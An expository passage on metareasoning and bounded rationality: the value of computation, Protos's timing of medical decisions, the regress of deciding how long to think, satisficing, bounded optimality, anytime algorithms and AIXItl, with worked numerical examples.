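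The agent also has to learn by trying things, and it considers only the current round's reward. A gambler can lose a few small bets on π and do better later, but Dennett's R1 could not have tested "pull out the wagon" more than once, so a theory of this kind could have helped it only if it had practised on similar wagons without bombs.

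## When is another step of thinking worth its cost?

R1 had only one chance to pull out the wagon, so it had to decide whether to act at once or spend another minute working out what would happen. Savage's gambler faces a similar choice between guessing a digit of π and paying to compute it. Since the 1950s, statisticians and computer scientists have tried to apply expected utility to such decisions about thinking.

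I. J. Good distinguished two standards of rationality in a 1952 paper, according to *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989). Type I rationality requires an agent to maximise expected utility without counting the cost of reasoning, while type II rationality includes that cost. If computing the digit costs more than the prize is worth, an agent that follows the type I standard computes it anyway, but one that follows the type II standard guesses.

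To apply the type II standard, an agent needs a way to estimate the value of a computation before running it. In 1966 the decision analyst Ronald Howard worked out how much a decision-maker should pay to learn a fact before choosing. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), J. E. Matheson and Good independently extended this idea in 1968 from learning facts to running computations. Good wanted to use it to choose which lines of play a chess program should examine.

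### Putting a price on a computation

Let U(b) be the expected utility of the best available action, given the agent's beliefs b. For the gambler, who has ten equally good guesses at a $10 prize, it is $1. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the standard definition of the value of computation in 1991, and Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, restate it. In symbols, the value of running a computation c is

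VOC(c, b) = E[U(b′)] − U(b) − E[total cost]

Here E is the average over the possible results, and b′ is what the agent will believe when it stops thinking, if it runs c first and then chooses any later computations as well as possible. The total cost covers c and those later computations. The agent should keep running whichever computation has the highest value until none has a positive value, and then act.

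Horvitz and colleagues define a similar quantity, the expected value of computation, for a given amount of extra work r, such as 30 more seconds:

EVC(r) = Σ p(v | r) × u(v) − u(v₀) − cost(r)

In this formula, v₀ is the result the agent has now, v is a result it might have after the extra work, p(v | r) is the probability of that result, and u measures how good it would be to act on a result.

When an agent can predict how its results will improve, the formula gives a simple rule for stopping. Horvitz (1990), in *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, considers a result whose value after r seconds is 1 − e^(−kr), which rises quickly at first and then levels off, while each second of delay reduces the net value by a fixed amount C. The agent should stop once the result's value is rising no faster than C per second, which happens after ln(k/C)/k seconds. If k is 0.02 and C is 0.001,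 that is about 150 seconds, when the result is worth 0.95 and the loss from delay is 0.15, for a net value of 0.80. Doubling C shortens the best thinking time to about 115 seconds, and if C is 0.02, the agent should act at once.

Both formulas require a probability for each result a computation might produce, but the usual axioms require the agent to be certain of such results already. Work on the value of computation avoids this problem by treating a program's output like the outcome of an experiment, which the agent cannot foresee. It assumes probabilities, such as one in ten for a digit of π, without explaining where they should come from.

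### Only a change of action pays

The gambler has a one in ten chance of guessing the digit and winning $10, so a guess is worth $1. Knowing the digit guarantees the $10, so computing it is worth up to $9. The gambler should compute it if that costs $8 and guess if it costs $12. A partial computation that revealed only whether the digit was odd or even would leave five candidates and raise the value of a guess to $2, so it would be worth up to $1.

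Now suppose the gambler holds a ticket on 7 and cannot exchange it. Computing the digit would satisfy their curiosity but not win them any money. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, states the general principle that computations are valuable only through the actions they change.

The principle follows from the definition. Suppose action A is best now and would still be best whatever further thinking showed. The thinking may raise or lower the agent's estimate of A's value, but an agent with sensible expectations about its own thinking expects that estimate to stay the same on average. The expected gain from thinking is therefore zero, while the thinking uses time or other resources.

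This principle gives Dennett's robots the test of relevance they needed. R1D1's proof about the colour of the walls had negative value because it could not have changed the decision to pull out the wagon, whereas a deduction about the bomb could have changed that decision and so was worth making. But to use the test, R1D1 would have had to estimate what each deduction was likely to show before making it, and these estimates also take computation.

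### Two computations that pay only together

A computation can also be worth running when its result alone cannot change the action, because it may make a later computation useful. Suppose option A is worth 0.6 for certain, and option B is worth 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1 and 0 otherwise. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the agent could compute either but has computed neither.

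| Bits computed | Chance that B pays | Best choice | Expected payoff before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | A | 0.6 |
| One | Still 1/2, whether the bit is 0 or 1 | A | 0.6 |
| Both | Either 0 or 1 | B if it pays, otherwise A | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 |

Computing both bits raises the expected payoff by 0.2, so it is worthwhile whenever each bit costs less than 0.1. But many practical methods look only one step ahead. They value a computation as if the agent had to act immediately afterwards:

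VOC₁(c, b) = E[U(b₁)] − U(b) − cost(c)

Here b₁ is what the agent will believe right after running c. Computing either bit alone leaves the expected payoff at 0.6, so its one-step value is minus its cost. If each bit costs 0.03, an agent that looks only one step ahead expects a loss of 0.03 and never starts, although computing both bits would bring a net gain of 0.14.

If working out each bit reduces the same agent's payoff by 0.15, the agent should not start when it has neither bit, because working out both would reduce its payoff by 0.3, more than they are worth together. But if it is given one bit, it should work out the other, which is then worth 0.2 before the 0.15 is subtracted.

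How often this matters depends on the problem. Callaway and colleagues note that looking one step ahead is optimal if each computation helps less than the one before. Horvitz cites a 1968 study by Anthony Gorry and Octo Barnett of a program that helped doctors diagnose congenital heart disease by choosing which test to do next. Considering longer sequences of tests did not significantly improve the program's accuracy. The bits example is an extreme case, because an agent learns nothing about option B from either bit alone.

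### Thinking as a decision process

To find the best way of thinking, an agent has to compare whole sequences of computations. Hay and colleagues describe this as a metalevel decision process, in which the moves are computations and the only outward action comes at the end. It has four parts:

- **States.** A state is the list of computations the agent has run so far, with their results.
- **Moves.** In each state the agent can run another computation or stop and act.
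- **Transitions.** A computation adds its result to the list. The probability of each result depends on the results already there.
- **Rewards.** Each computation costs a fixed amount c. When the agent stops, it receives the expected utility of the option that looks best.

A policy specifies which move to make in each state. Its value is the expected utility of the option finally chosen, minus c times the expected number of computations. If c is below 0.1, the best policy for the two bits is to compute both and then choose. If c is above 0.1, the best policy is to take option A at once.

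Hay and colleagues mainly study computations that are simulations. Suppose each option has an unknown success rate, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each simulation of an option ends in success or failure. After s successes in n simulations, the agent's estimate of the option's success rate is (s + 1)/(n + 2). For example, three successes in four simulations give an estimate of 4/6, or about 0.67.

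They prove that the average number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. The value of perfect information is how much the agent would gain if it could learn everything relevant for free. With the two bits this is 0.2, so at a cost of 0.05 a bit the agent should run no more than four computations on average. (It actually needs two.)

A single episode of thinking may have no maximum length, even though the average length has a limit. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and the other succeeds either one time in three or two times in three, with equal probability. What the agent believes about the uncertain option depends only on the difference between its simulated successes and failures. If simulations take little enough computation, the best policy may be to continue until either successes or failures are ahead by two. But starting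 from a tie, the next two simulations produce another tie with probability 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9. The chance of needing more than 20 simulations is about 3 in 10,000, and no number is a guaranteed maximum.

After a long run of ties, an agent may have spent more money on thinking than the decision was ever worth, and still be right to continue, because it can't recover that money and it faces the same choice as at the start. It will still stop eventually with probability 1.

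Hay and colleagues prove that whenever an agent that looks only one step ahead would run a computation, the best policy would run one too, so a one-step agent can stop too early but never too late. They also prove that stopping in a state is best if a one-step agent would stop there and in every state that further thinking could lead to. The two-bit example fails this condition, because a one-step agent that was given one bit would compute the other.

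This second result can give a firm limit on how long an agent should think. Suppose the agent compares an uncertain option with one that has a known value λ between 0 and 1. After n simulations of the uncertain option, one more can improve the decision by at most λ(1 − λ)/(n + 3). Once this bound is no greater than c, it stays that way because n only grows. The agent should therefore never run more than λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 simulations. At a cost of 0.01, the limit is 22 simulations if the known option is worth 0.5 and 6 if it is worth 0.9.

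### Which computation to run first

The best computation to run can depend on an option that the computation gives no information about. In an example from Hay and colleagues, option 1 is equally likely to pay −1.5 or 1.5, option 2 is equally likely to pay 0.25 or 1.75, and option 3 pays a known amount. The agent can find out what option 1 or option 2 pays, at a cost of 0.2 each.

If option 3 pays 0, the agent would take option 2, which pays 1 on average. Finding out exactly what option 2 pays would not immediately change that choice, since even 0.25 is better than the average of 0 from either alternative. Investigating option 1 is more useful because half the time it turns out to pay 1.5, which raises the expected payoff from 1 to 1.25.

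If option 3 pays 1, the agent can take it instead when option 2 turns out to pay only 0.25. Investigating option 2 now raises the expected payoff to 1.375, while investigating option 1 still raises it only to 1.25. So the agent should investigate option 2 first in this case and option 1 first in the other, even though options 1 and 2 are the same in both. This remains true if the agent can do another computation afterwards.

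Such reversals cannot happen in the standard bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payout rates. The gambler can score each machine on its own record alone and always play the one with the highest score. Many game-playing programs have used bandit methods to decide which moves to simulate, but Hay and colleagues argue that these methods do not fit. Every pull of a slot machine wins or loses real money, so a gambler has a reason to avoid machines that seem poor. Simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, and may be just as informative. Bandit methods also have no rule for when to stop simulating and make a move.

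Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" policy, which can look any number of steps ahead but evaluates computations about only one option at a time. It would solve the problem of the two bits, because both concern option B. In tests with 25 options and a wide range of penalties for computing, it did significantly better than a one-step policy and a leading bandit method, even when the latter was given a good stopping rule. The one-step policy soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice.

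They also tested their approach in Go, on a small 9-by-9 board. They modified a strong program called Pachi so that it estimated the value of each simulation when choosing among its immediate moves, but kept its usual bandit method for positions further ahead. When no further simulation seemed worthwhile, the program moved and saved its unused simulations for later turns. With a budget of 10,000 simulations a move, it won 64% of its games against the unmodified bandit method. The advantage was largest for medium budgets, because stopping early led to poor moves when the budget was small, and the saved simulations added little when it was large.

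The opponent was not Pachi's most powerful version, so the result shows an improvement to one method, not a new standard of play. Sezener also criticises the program's simplifying assumption that each immediate move has a fixed value. The value of a chess or Go move depends on how well the player will think later. A chess player short of time may be right to avoid a complicated move that would be excellent with an hour to spare. Sezener therefore defines two values for a move, one that assumes no further thinking and one that assumes unlimited further thinking. Search programs based on these values did about as well as the best alternative or better in two test environments, one of them peg solitaire.

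### Protos and the cost of delay in medicine

Eric Horvitz built a program called Protos to test the expected value of computation on urgent medical decisions. In one example, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing. If she is in respiratory failure, she needs a mechanical ventilator at once, and delay could lead to cardiac arrest. If she is not, a ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. The doctor should use the ventilator if the probability of respiratory failure is above a threshold that depends on how bad each mistake would be.

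Protos calculated such probabilities from Bayesian networks, the task that Cooper proved to be NP-hard. It divided the calculation into many subproblems. After solving each one, it had an upper and a lower limit on the final probability, and these limits moved closer together as it solved more. In an early test on a network with 37 variables, the gap between them halved about every 36 seconds.

Before each subproblem, Protos estimated whether solving it was worth the delay. It assumed that the final probability was equally likely to lie anywhere between the current limits, and calculated how much narrowing those limits would improve the choice of treatment on average. When the expected improvement no longer exceeded the harm from waiting, Protos recommended the treatment that looked best.

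In one of Horvitz's cases, a patient has very low blood pressure, a racing heart and too little oxygen in the blood. The cause is either failure of the heart's main pumping chamber or low blood volume. The treatments conflict, because doctors give fluid for low blood volume and remove it for heart failure. With the utilities Horvitz used, a doctor who acts immediately should treat for heart failure only if its probability is above 0.8.

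The full calculation had 108 subproblems and took 865 seconds. Protos stopped after one subproblem, at 9 seconds, and recommended treating for low blood volume. On a scale from 0 to 1, this recommendation was worth 0.72, and finishing the calculation first would have been worth 0.66. An infinitely fast computer would also have scored 0.72.

With different evidence and a higher penalty for delay, Protos stopped after 89 seconds and again recommended treating for low blood volume. A full calculation would have recommended treating for heart failure, which would have scored 0.23 if the calculation had been instant. Protos scored 0.21, while waiting for the full calculation and treating for heart failure 14 minutes later would have scored only 0.18.

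The second case also shows the weakness of short lookahead. Thinking became worthwhile again at about 120 seconds, but Protos had already stopped because it did not look that far ahead. Horvitz wrote that this was uncommon, and that looking one step ahead usually gave the same answer as looking further.

Horvitz scored Protos in nine cases. Its gain over finishing the calculation ranged from 0 to 0.51, with a median of 0.05. He also compared it with a much simpler rule of stopping once both limits were on the same side of the treatment threshold, when more calculation could not change the decision. Protos stopped at the same point as this rule in six cases and gained between 0.01 and 0.04 over the rule in the other three. Most of the benefit therefore came from skipping calculation that could no longer change the decision, and fairly little came from estimating the value of each step.

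These scores also depend on Horvitz's assumptions. He deliberately exaggerated the stakes and the harm from delay, because his networks were too small to make ordinary medical decisions difficult for the program. In the first case, the value of treating heart failure falls by more than half in 15 minutes. He calculated the scores from the same networks and utilities that Protos used, so they show that Protos managed its time well if those were accurate, but not that patients would have done better. The 1989 test ran on a 17-megahertz processor, and a modern computer would probably finish the same calculations almost at once. The trade-off would then matter only for larger networks or more urgent decisions.

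### Learning what a computation is worth

Protos needed formulas that Horvitz had derived for its particular kind of calculation. Callaway and colleagues looked for a more general method. The exact value of a computation depends on every sequence of computations that might follow, so finding it usually takes far too long. But if further thinking never makes decisions worse on average, the expected improvement from thinking is at least the improvement expected from one computation and at most the value of perfect information.

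Their method, Bayesian metalevel policy search, estimates the value of a computation by mixing these two limits:

estimated VOC = w₁ × (one-step gain) + w₂ × (gain from knowing everything) + w₃ × (gain from knowing everything relevant to c) − w₄ × cost(c)

These gains are before costs are subtracted. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1, and w₄ is at least 1 to allow for the cost of later computations. The program learns the weights by trying different values on many practice problems and keeping the values that give the highest reward after costs.

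For the two bits, the one-step gain is 0 and the gain from knowing everything is 0.2. With w₂ = 1 and w₄ = 2, the estimate for the first bit is 0.2 minus twice the cost of a bit, which is exactly right. A program that used these weights would compute both bits whenever each cost less than 0.1. Training does not always find weights that fit exactly, but it can correct the one-step method's tendency to stop too early.

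Callaway and colleagues compared several methods on problems with two to five options, in which the program could run up to 24 simulations before choosing. They averaged the results over a range of simulation costs:

| Method | Average reward after costs |
|---|---|
| Best possible policy | 0.660 |
| Blinkered policy | 0.656 |
| Learned weights | 0.654 |
| One-step lookahead | 0.60 |
| Deep Q-network, a general-purpose learning method | 0.58 |
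| Always thinking as long as possible | 0.20 |

The learned weights came within 1% of the best possible reward, although the blinkered policy did slightly better. On problems that required planning a sequence of moves, the learned weights did best of the methods that could handle large problems. Their reward was 0.392 per move, compared with 0.368 for a version of the blinkered policy and 0.307 for one-step lookahead. Always thinking as long as possible lost 1.740 per move, because the penalty for the computations far exceeded the reward they added.

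They also simulated an emergency in which a tornado is approaching and a manager has 24 hours and one supercomputer to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that is badly hit, so the manager should evacuate any city with more than a 5% chance of serious damage. Each weather simulation takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours and predicts whether one city will need evacuation.

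Every city starts with a 10% chance of serious damage, so without simulations the manager would evacuate them all. One reassuring simulation lowers a city's chance to exactly 5%, which makes evacuating and staying equally good, so the manager gains nothing from a single simulation. A second reassuring one lowers the chance to about 3.3%, which makes staying better. Like the two bits, the simulations are useful only together, so a manager who looked one step ahead would see no reason to run any.

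The learned method's choice of simulations led to better evacuation decisions than spreading simulations evenly across the cities. Each choice took a few milliseconds, so choosing used very little of the 24 hours. However, even spreading was the only comparison, and the emergency was hypothetical.

The method has trouble with large problems because its running time grows exponentially with the number of places a plan might pass through, as Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021) report in *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning*. To reduce the work, their program first chooses a goal by considering only how good each destination is, and then plans a route to it. This let them find good strategies for larger problems, and teaching people those strategies improved their performance on tasks that required planning up to eight steps ahead.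 Choosing the goal first could miss a good plan when a destination looks attractive but every route to it is bad.

Another limitation, which Callaway and colleagues mention, is that the program needs an exact model of its own computations, including the resources each one uses and how likely each result is. Weather simulations are easy to model because they are all alike and each answers one question about one city. Researchers have since used the value of computation to train language models, whose reasoning steps are much less uniform. R1D1 would have needed a list of the deductions it could make and a fair idea of what each was likely to show, and Dennett's story gives it neither.

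## How can an agent settle how long to think without thinking about that too?

Even with such a list, R1D1 would have had to compare the deductions before making any of them, while the bomb's timer ran. It could first work out how long to spend comparing, but that takes time too. An agent that tries to choose the best amount of thought faces a regress, because each decision about how long to think also requires thought.

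### A decision about every decision

Conlisk (1996), in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, describes the regress as a series of problems. P is the original problem, such as which digit of π to bet on. F(P) is P with the work of solving it taken into account, so it includes choosing how long to work on P. Solving F(P) also takes work, which leads to a third problem, F(F(P)), and so on without end.

Suppose Savage's gambler can still win $10 and a guess is still worth $1, but computing the digit is equally likely to cost $2 or $16, depending on which method the computer uses. The gambler can pay 50 cents to find out which cost applies.

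- **P** is the choice of a digit.
- **F(P)** is the choice between guessing and computing. Computing costs $9 on average, so it is worth $1, the same as a guess.
- **F(F(P))** is the choice of whether to spend the 50 cents first. A gambler who does so will compute when the cost is $2 and guess when it is $16. This brings in $8 half the time and $1 the other half, or $4 on average after the 50 cents.

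Conlisk recommends that economists stop at F(P) because he finds F(F(P)) "overly convoluted". That may be reasonable for modelling, but in this case stopping there would cost the gambler $3 a bet.

Economists and statisticians noticed the regress early but mostly wrote little about it. Savage suspected in 1954 that treating calculation as an act to decide on would lead to "fruitless and endless regression". The economist Leif Johansen concluded in 1977 that at some point a person has to decide on intuitive grounds. Conlisk found only three papers that discussed the regress in any detail. In the earliest, Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser (1988) considered it as a difficulty for the theory that agents optimise.

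The regress is more troubling because each problem is often harder than the one before. Suppose a chess program has time to examine only 10 of 100 positions. It has about 17 trillion sets of ten to choose from, and picking the best set could easily take longer than examining all 100 positions. Conlisk therefore asks why an agent that cannot solve P should be able to solve F(P). His best answer is that someone who repeatedly faces similar problems may drift towards the right amount of thought by trial and error. This works only if the problems stay hard, the right amount of thought stays the same and the person's adjustments settle on it. Conlisk considers these conditions delicate.

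### Lipman's closed hierarchy

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, asked whether an economist can completely describe such an agent despite the regress. In his example, one action pays $100. The other pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime, and $200 if it is not. The agent can see the number, so it has all the facts, but it does not know which action pays more.

The economist starts with the two actions, then adds the agent's uncertainty about whether the number is prime. The agent could try to find out with a calculator, so the economist adds that option too. But the agent may not know whether its calculator can handle 500 digits. It could also buy a book of algorithms, without knowing how much the book would help. The description is complete once it includes every way the agent could reduce its uncertainty and all its uncertainty about those options.

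Even an infinite sequence of numbered levels is generally not enough. A procedure could run a computation about the first level, then one about the second, then one about the third, and never stop. It would not belong to any numbered level, because it would always go on to use the next one. Lipman therefore adds a level after all the numbered ones and continues from there, which makes the sequence transfinite. He proves that it always reaches a point where there is nothing left to add.

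His proof requires a limit on how many aspects of the agent's uncertainty a single computation can draw on. Without one, the agent would have a different computation for every set of possible states. Any set has more subsets than members, so there would always be more options than the description of the agent's uncertainty could cover. Lipman's limit can itself be infinite, so it excludes very little. The numbered levels are enough by themselves if three stricter conditions hold:

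- each computation has a finite number of possible results;
- there is a maximum number of computations in any procedure;
- each computation draws on a finite number of aspects of the agent's uncertainty.

A real computer with a deadline would presumably meet all three.

Lipman assumes that once the description is complete, the agent takes whichever option it perceives as best. The agent has no further decision to make about how to decide, because the options already include every way of deciding. Lipman concludes that economists can consistently describe a limited agent as choosing the best procedure, so long as "best" means best as the agent sees it.

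This answers a charge of inconsistency against economists, but it gives the agent little help, because only the economist goes through the levels. Lipman also takes the agent's perceptions as given, and they may be badly wrong. Someone could object that an agent might have a fair idea of what each option is worth without having worked out which is worth most. Lipman would say that the economist has then misdescribed the agent's perceptions. That makes the assumption hard to refute, but it also means that no one can use the theory to make predictions until someone has established how the agent sees its options.

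### Settling for good enough

Simon's satisficing needs much less calculation. The agent looks at options one at a time and takes the first that reaches its aspiration level, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as a threshold for a minimally acceptable outcome. To know when to stop, the agent only has to compare each option with the threshold, though something still has to set that threshold.

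Suppose someone is looking for a flat. Each flat is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, and each viewing costs 0.02. The average results depend on the aspiration level:

| Aspiration level | Viewings | Value of the flat | Value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | −0.01 |

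The best level is 0.8. For someone who already has a flat worth 0.8, one more viewing would bring an average improvement of 0.2²/2 = 0.02, which is exactly what it costs. Finding this level requires knowing the range of flats and the cost of a viewing, and solving a small optimisation problem, so the regress returns. But in this example the person doesn't need to be very accurate, because any level between 0.6 and 0.9 gives at least 94% of the best result. Setting the level much too high does far more harm than setting it much too low.

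Agents can also adjust their aspirations as they go. Simon suggested that the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are not. The economist Reinhard Selten developed a version for people with several goals, such as low rent, enough space and a short commute, that they cannot combine into one score. Each goal has its own aspiration level, which the person raises or lowers depending on what turns out to be available.

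A rule like this ends the regress because the agent follows it without having chosen it. But nothing guarantees that the rule is good. Someone looking for a flat who lowers the level after every disappointing viewing might end up with a poor flat after three unlucky days.

### A fixed charge for planning

Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, tried to keep the optimisation and make it cheap. They studied agents that can plan a computation before running it, for example by reorganising a Bayesian network so that the calculation goes faster. The total time has three parts:

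t = tₑ + tₘ + tₘₘ

Here tₑ is the time spent running the computation, tₘ is the time spent planning it, and tₘₘ is the time spent deciding how to divide the remaining time between planning and running.

If the agent needs one definite answer as soon as possible, it should keep planning as long as another second of planning saves more than a second of computation. Suppose a computation takes 100 seconds without planning, and m seconds of planning reduce that to 100/(1 + m). The agent should then plan for 9 seconds and run the computation for 10. It will finish in 19 seconds plus tₘₘ, the time it takes to decide how long to plan. If tₘₘ is small, this is about five times as fast as with no planning.

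Horvitz and Breese also consider the case where results improve gradually and delay does harm. Suppose the result is worth 1 − 1/((1 + m)e) after m seconds of planning and e seconds of running, and each second of delay reduces that value by 0.001. The best division is again 9 seconds of planning and 10 of running. If the reduction per second is eight times as large, the agent should plan for 4 seconds and run for 5.

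They stop the regress by treating tₘₘ as a constant. They have already derived formulas for the best division, so the agent only has to put in a few numbers, which takes the same short time on every problem. In one of their examples, this step takes 0.01 seconds and delay costs 0.04 a second, so the step costs 0.0004, while the finished computation is worth 0.23 after all costs. Thinking about whether to use the formula could save at most 0.0004, so it is hardly worth doing. An agent can safely end the regress with a fixed check like this one if the check costs little. For example, a gambler who always pays the 50 cents to find out what a computation costs can never lose more than 50 cents a bet by doing so.

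But the formulas assume that the agent already knows how much faster the computation will run with planning. Horvitz and Breese also had to do the difficult work of deriving them in advance, and the agent benefits from that work every time it faces a problem of that kind.

### Optimising the program

Russell and Subramanian's main idea in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) is to move the hard thinking to the designer. They argue that a standard of good design should compare programs, because designers control the program, which then produces the agent's thoughts and actions.

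An agent function specifies what an agent does at each moment, given everything it has observed so far. "Do nothing" is one of the possible actions, since an agent may still be thinking. A program running on a particular machine M produces one agent function. The feasible agent functions are those that some program can produce on that machine:

Feasible(M) = {f : some program l that M can run produces f}

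A function can be computable without being feasible. Perfect chess play is computable, because a program that searches every line to the end of the game would eventually find a perfect move. Under tournament rules, however, the program would lose on time before making that move. Russell and Subramanian call a program calculatively rational if it eventually returns the choice that was best when it started, and they note that such a chess program might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Much of early AI research aimed at calculative rationality and relied on later improvements in speed.

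To compare programs, the designer needs a set of environments the agent might face, with a probability p(E) for each environment E. The value of a program l on machine M is the average of its results:

V(l, M) = Σ p(E) × V(l, M, E)

V(l, M, E) is the utility of everything that happens when machine M runs program l in environment E, including the consequences of any delay. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program M can run has a higher value.

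Some program always meets this standard. A chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory has about 67 million bits, so it can hold any one of about 2 to the power of 67 million programs. At least one of them must have the best expected results against a given group of opponents. Good's type II rationality can demand more. Russell and Subramanian interpret it as requiring the best possible series of computations for each decision, and there may be no program that can always find that series in time.

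Bounded optimality also removes the regress from the agent, because the best program does not have to contain a justification for how long it thinks. It may think about its own thinking where that helps, or use a fixed rule or a table where that works better. Either way, it is a single program of finite length, and its value already accounts for the time it spends deciding how to decide.

### Three procedures and an uncertain deadline

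Russell and Subramanian prove that certain simple programs are bounded-optimal. Their example is a machine that sorts letters into bins by reading their postcodes. It has several decision procedures, each with a running time and a quality, which is the expected value of acting on its answer. A program is a sequence of these procedures. The machine gets a warning when the next letter is about to arrive, and then acts on the best answer it has so far.

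Suppose there are three procedures. The first takes 2 seconds and has quality 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and has quality 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and has quality 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to come at any time from 0 to 10 seconds, and a machine with no answer by then scores zero.

If the machine runs all three in order, it has the first answer after 2 seconds and the second after 7. The third would take until 14 seconds, so it never finishes. The deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds half the time, and after 7 seconds three times in ten. The sequence is therefore worth

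0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25

The third procedure gives the highest-quality answer but finishes only three times in ten, so running it alone is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The first alone is worth 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the second alone is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the same as the sequence. Starting with the quick procedure gives the machine an answer to fall back on, but here the delay to the better answer cancels the benefit. If the first procedure took 1 second instead of 2, running the first and then the second would be worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.30, more than any procedure alone.

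Sequences are useful only because the deadline is uncertain. If the deadline is known in advance, the best program is the single best procedure that finishes in time, which is the second for a deadline at 6 seconds and the third for one at 8. If there is no deadline but each second reduces the answer's value by a fixed amount, the best program is again a single procedure, the one with the highest quality after subtracting that loss. At 0.05 a second, the three procedures are worth 0.10, 0.25 and 0.35, so the machine should run only the third. Running the others first would delay the final answer without improving it.

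Russell and Subramanian simulated the mail sorter with 40 neural networks that differed in speed and accuracy. When letters arrived at about six a minute, the rate at which the machine performed best, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. The sequence performed just as well when letters arrived at more irregular intervals, while the single network did worse.

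### Making a procedure interruptible

An anytime algorithm is a procedure that can be interrupted at any moment and gives better answers the longer it runs. The computer scientists Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the name in 1988. Horvitz's medical program Protos worked this way, narrowing its limits on a probability with each step. An agent with an anytime algorithm does not have to predict the deadline or choose a thinking time in advance, provided something signals when to act.

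Many procedures are not like this. They have to know at the start how long they have, and give no useful answer if they stop early. Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein showed in 1991 how to turn such a procedure into an interruptible one. The agent runs it with a time limit of 1 second, then again with limits of 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and keeps the latest answer. On a machine four times as fast, the answer is always at least as good as if the agent had known the deadline from the start and used the original machine:

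1. Suppose the interruption comes after t seconds. Because the limits double, one of them is at least t and less than 2t.
2. All the runs up to and including that one add up to less than twice its limit, and so to less than 4t.
3. The faster machine finishes this work in less than t seconds.

If the interruption comes after 5 seconds, for example, the run with a limit of 8 seconds is good enough. The faster machine has already finished that run, because it completes the runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, 15 seconds in total, in 3.75 seconds. On the original machine, the agent gets an answer at least as good as the procedure would have given in a quarter of the time. Zilberstein and his colleagues later proved that no other schedule on a single processor can guarantee a factor smaller than four.

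Russell and Subramanian use this construction in a looser version of their standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. Complexity theory ignores constant factors, so that an algorithm counts as optimal if no other is more than a fixed number of times faster on large problems. They treat agents in the same way. Let V*(l, M, n) be the worst result of program l on machine M in environments of complexity n. Then l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that

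V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

for every program l′ and every n above n₀, where kM is a machine k times as fast as M. In other words, the program needs only a faster machine to match every rival. With the doubling construction, one program can meet this standard whatever the deadline, so a designer can build it without knowing how urgent each task will be. The guarantee is only useful if k is small. A program that needed a machine 10⁵⁰ times as fast would pass the test and still lose every game of chess on time.

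The interruptible program also needs a signal to stop. If each second of thinking lowers the value of the result and nothing interrupts the program, it will keep doubling its time limit until the loss from delay exceeds any possible benefit. Russell and Subramanian solve this by giving the program an aspiration level, which the designer calculates from the best program for that rate of loss. This is the threshold in Simon's satisficing, now with a designer to set it. Russell and Subramanian leave aside deadlines that arrive without warning, where an agent that keeps thinking is "walking blindfolded towards the utility cliff". R1D1 seems to have been in this position.

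### Players who cannot count the rounds

Restricting the choice to programs a machine can run may also change which behaviour is best. Suppose two players play the Prisoner's Dilemma ten times. In each round, both get 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Two players with unlimited computing power will defect in every round. In the last round, neither has anything to lose by defecting. Both know this, so cooperating in the ninth round cannot earn cooperation in the tenth, and they defect in the ninth as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

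Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that the argument can fail for players with limited memory. He modelled each player as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that changes state according to the other player's last move. Tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move, needs only two states. An automaton that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth has to count the rounds, which takes ten states.

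Suppose both players play tit for tat and have at most nine states, so neither can wait until the tenth round to defect. A player could defect in the ninth round and gain 1, but the other would then defect in the tenth, and the first player would lose 2. So neither player can do better by switching to another program, and they cooperate in every round.

According to Russell and Subramanian, Neyman's theorem also covers much larger automata. An essentially cooperative equilibrium exists as long as the number of states grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds. In their view, the theorem is a result about bounded optimality with limited memory instead of limited speed, and it depends on choosing programs rather than single moves.

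The theorem applies only when the players' memory in bits is small compared with the number of rounds, because a memory of b bits has 2ᵇ states. Ten bits are enough to count a thousand rounds, and any phone has billions. Limited memory therefore does not explain why people or computers cooperate in a game of ten rounds. Two automata that always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

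### AIXItl

Marcus Hutter's AIXItl, from 2000, is a different attempt to define the best agent with limited computation. It is a bounded version of AIXI, an ideal agent that predicts the results of its actions by Solomonoff induction, which no computer can fully carry out, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. AIXItl considers only programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps for each action. It works in two stages:

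1. Before acting, it searches through all proofs up to a certain length. It keeps the programs for which it finds a proof that they never overstate the reward they will earn.
2. At each turn, it runs all the programs it has kept. Each one recommends an action and states how much reward it expects. AIXItl follows the one that claims the most.

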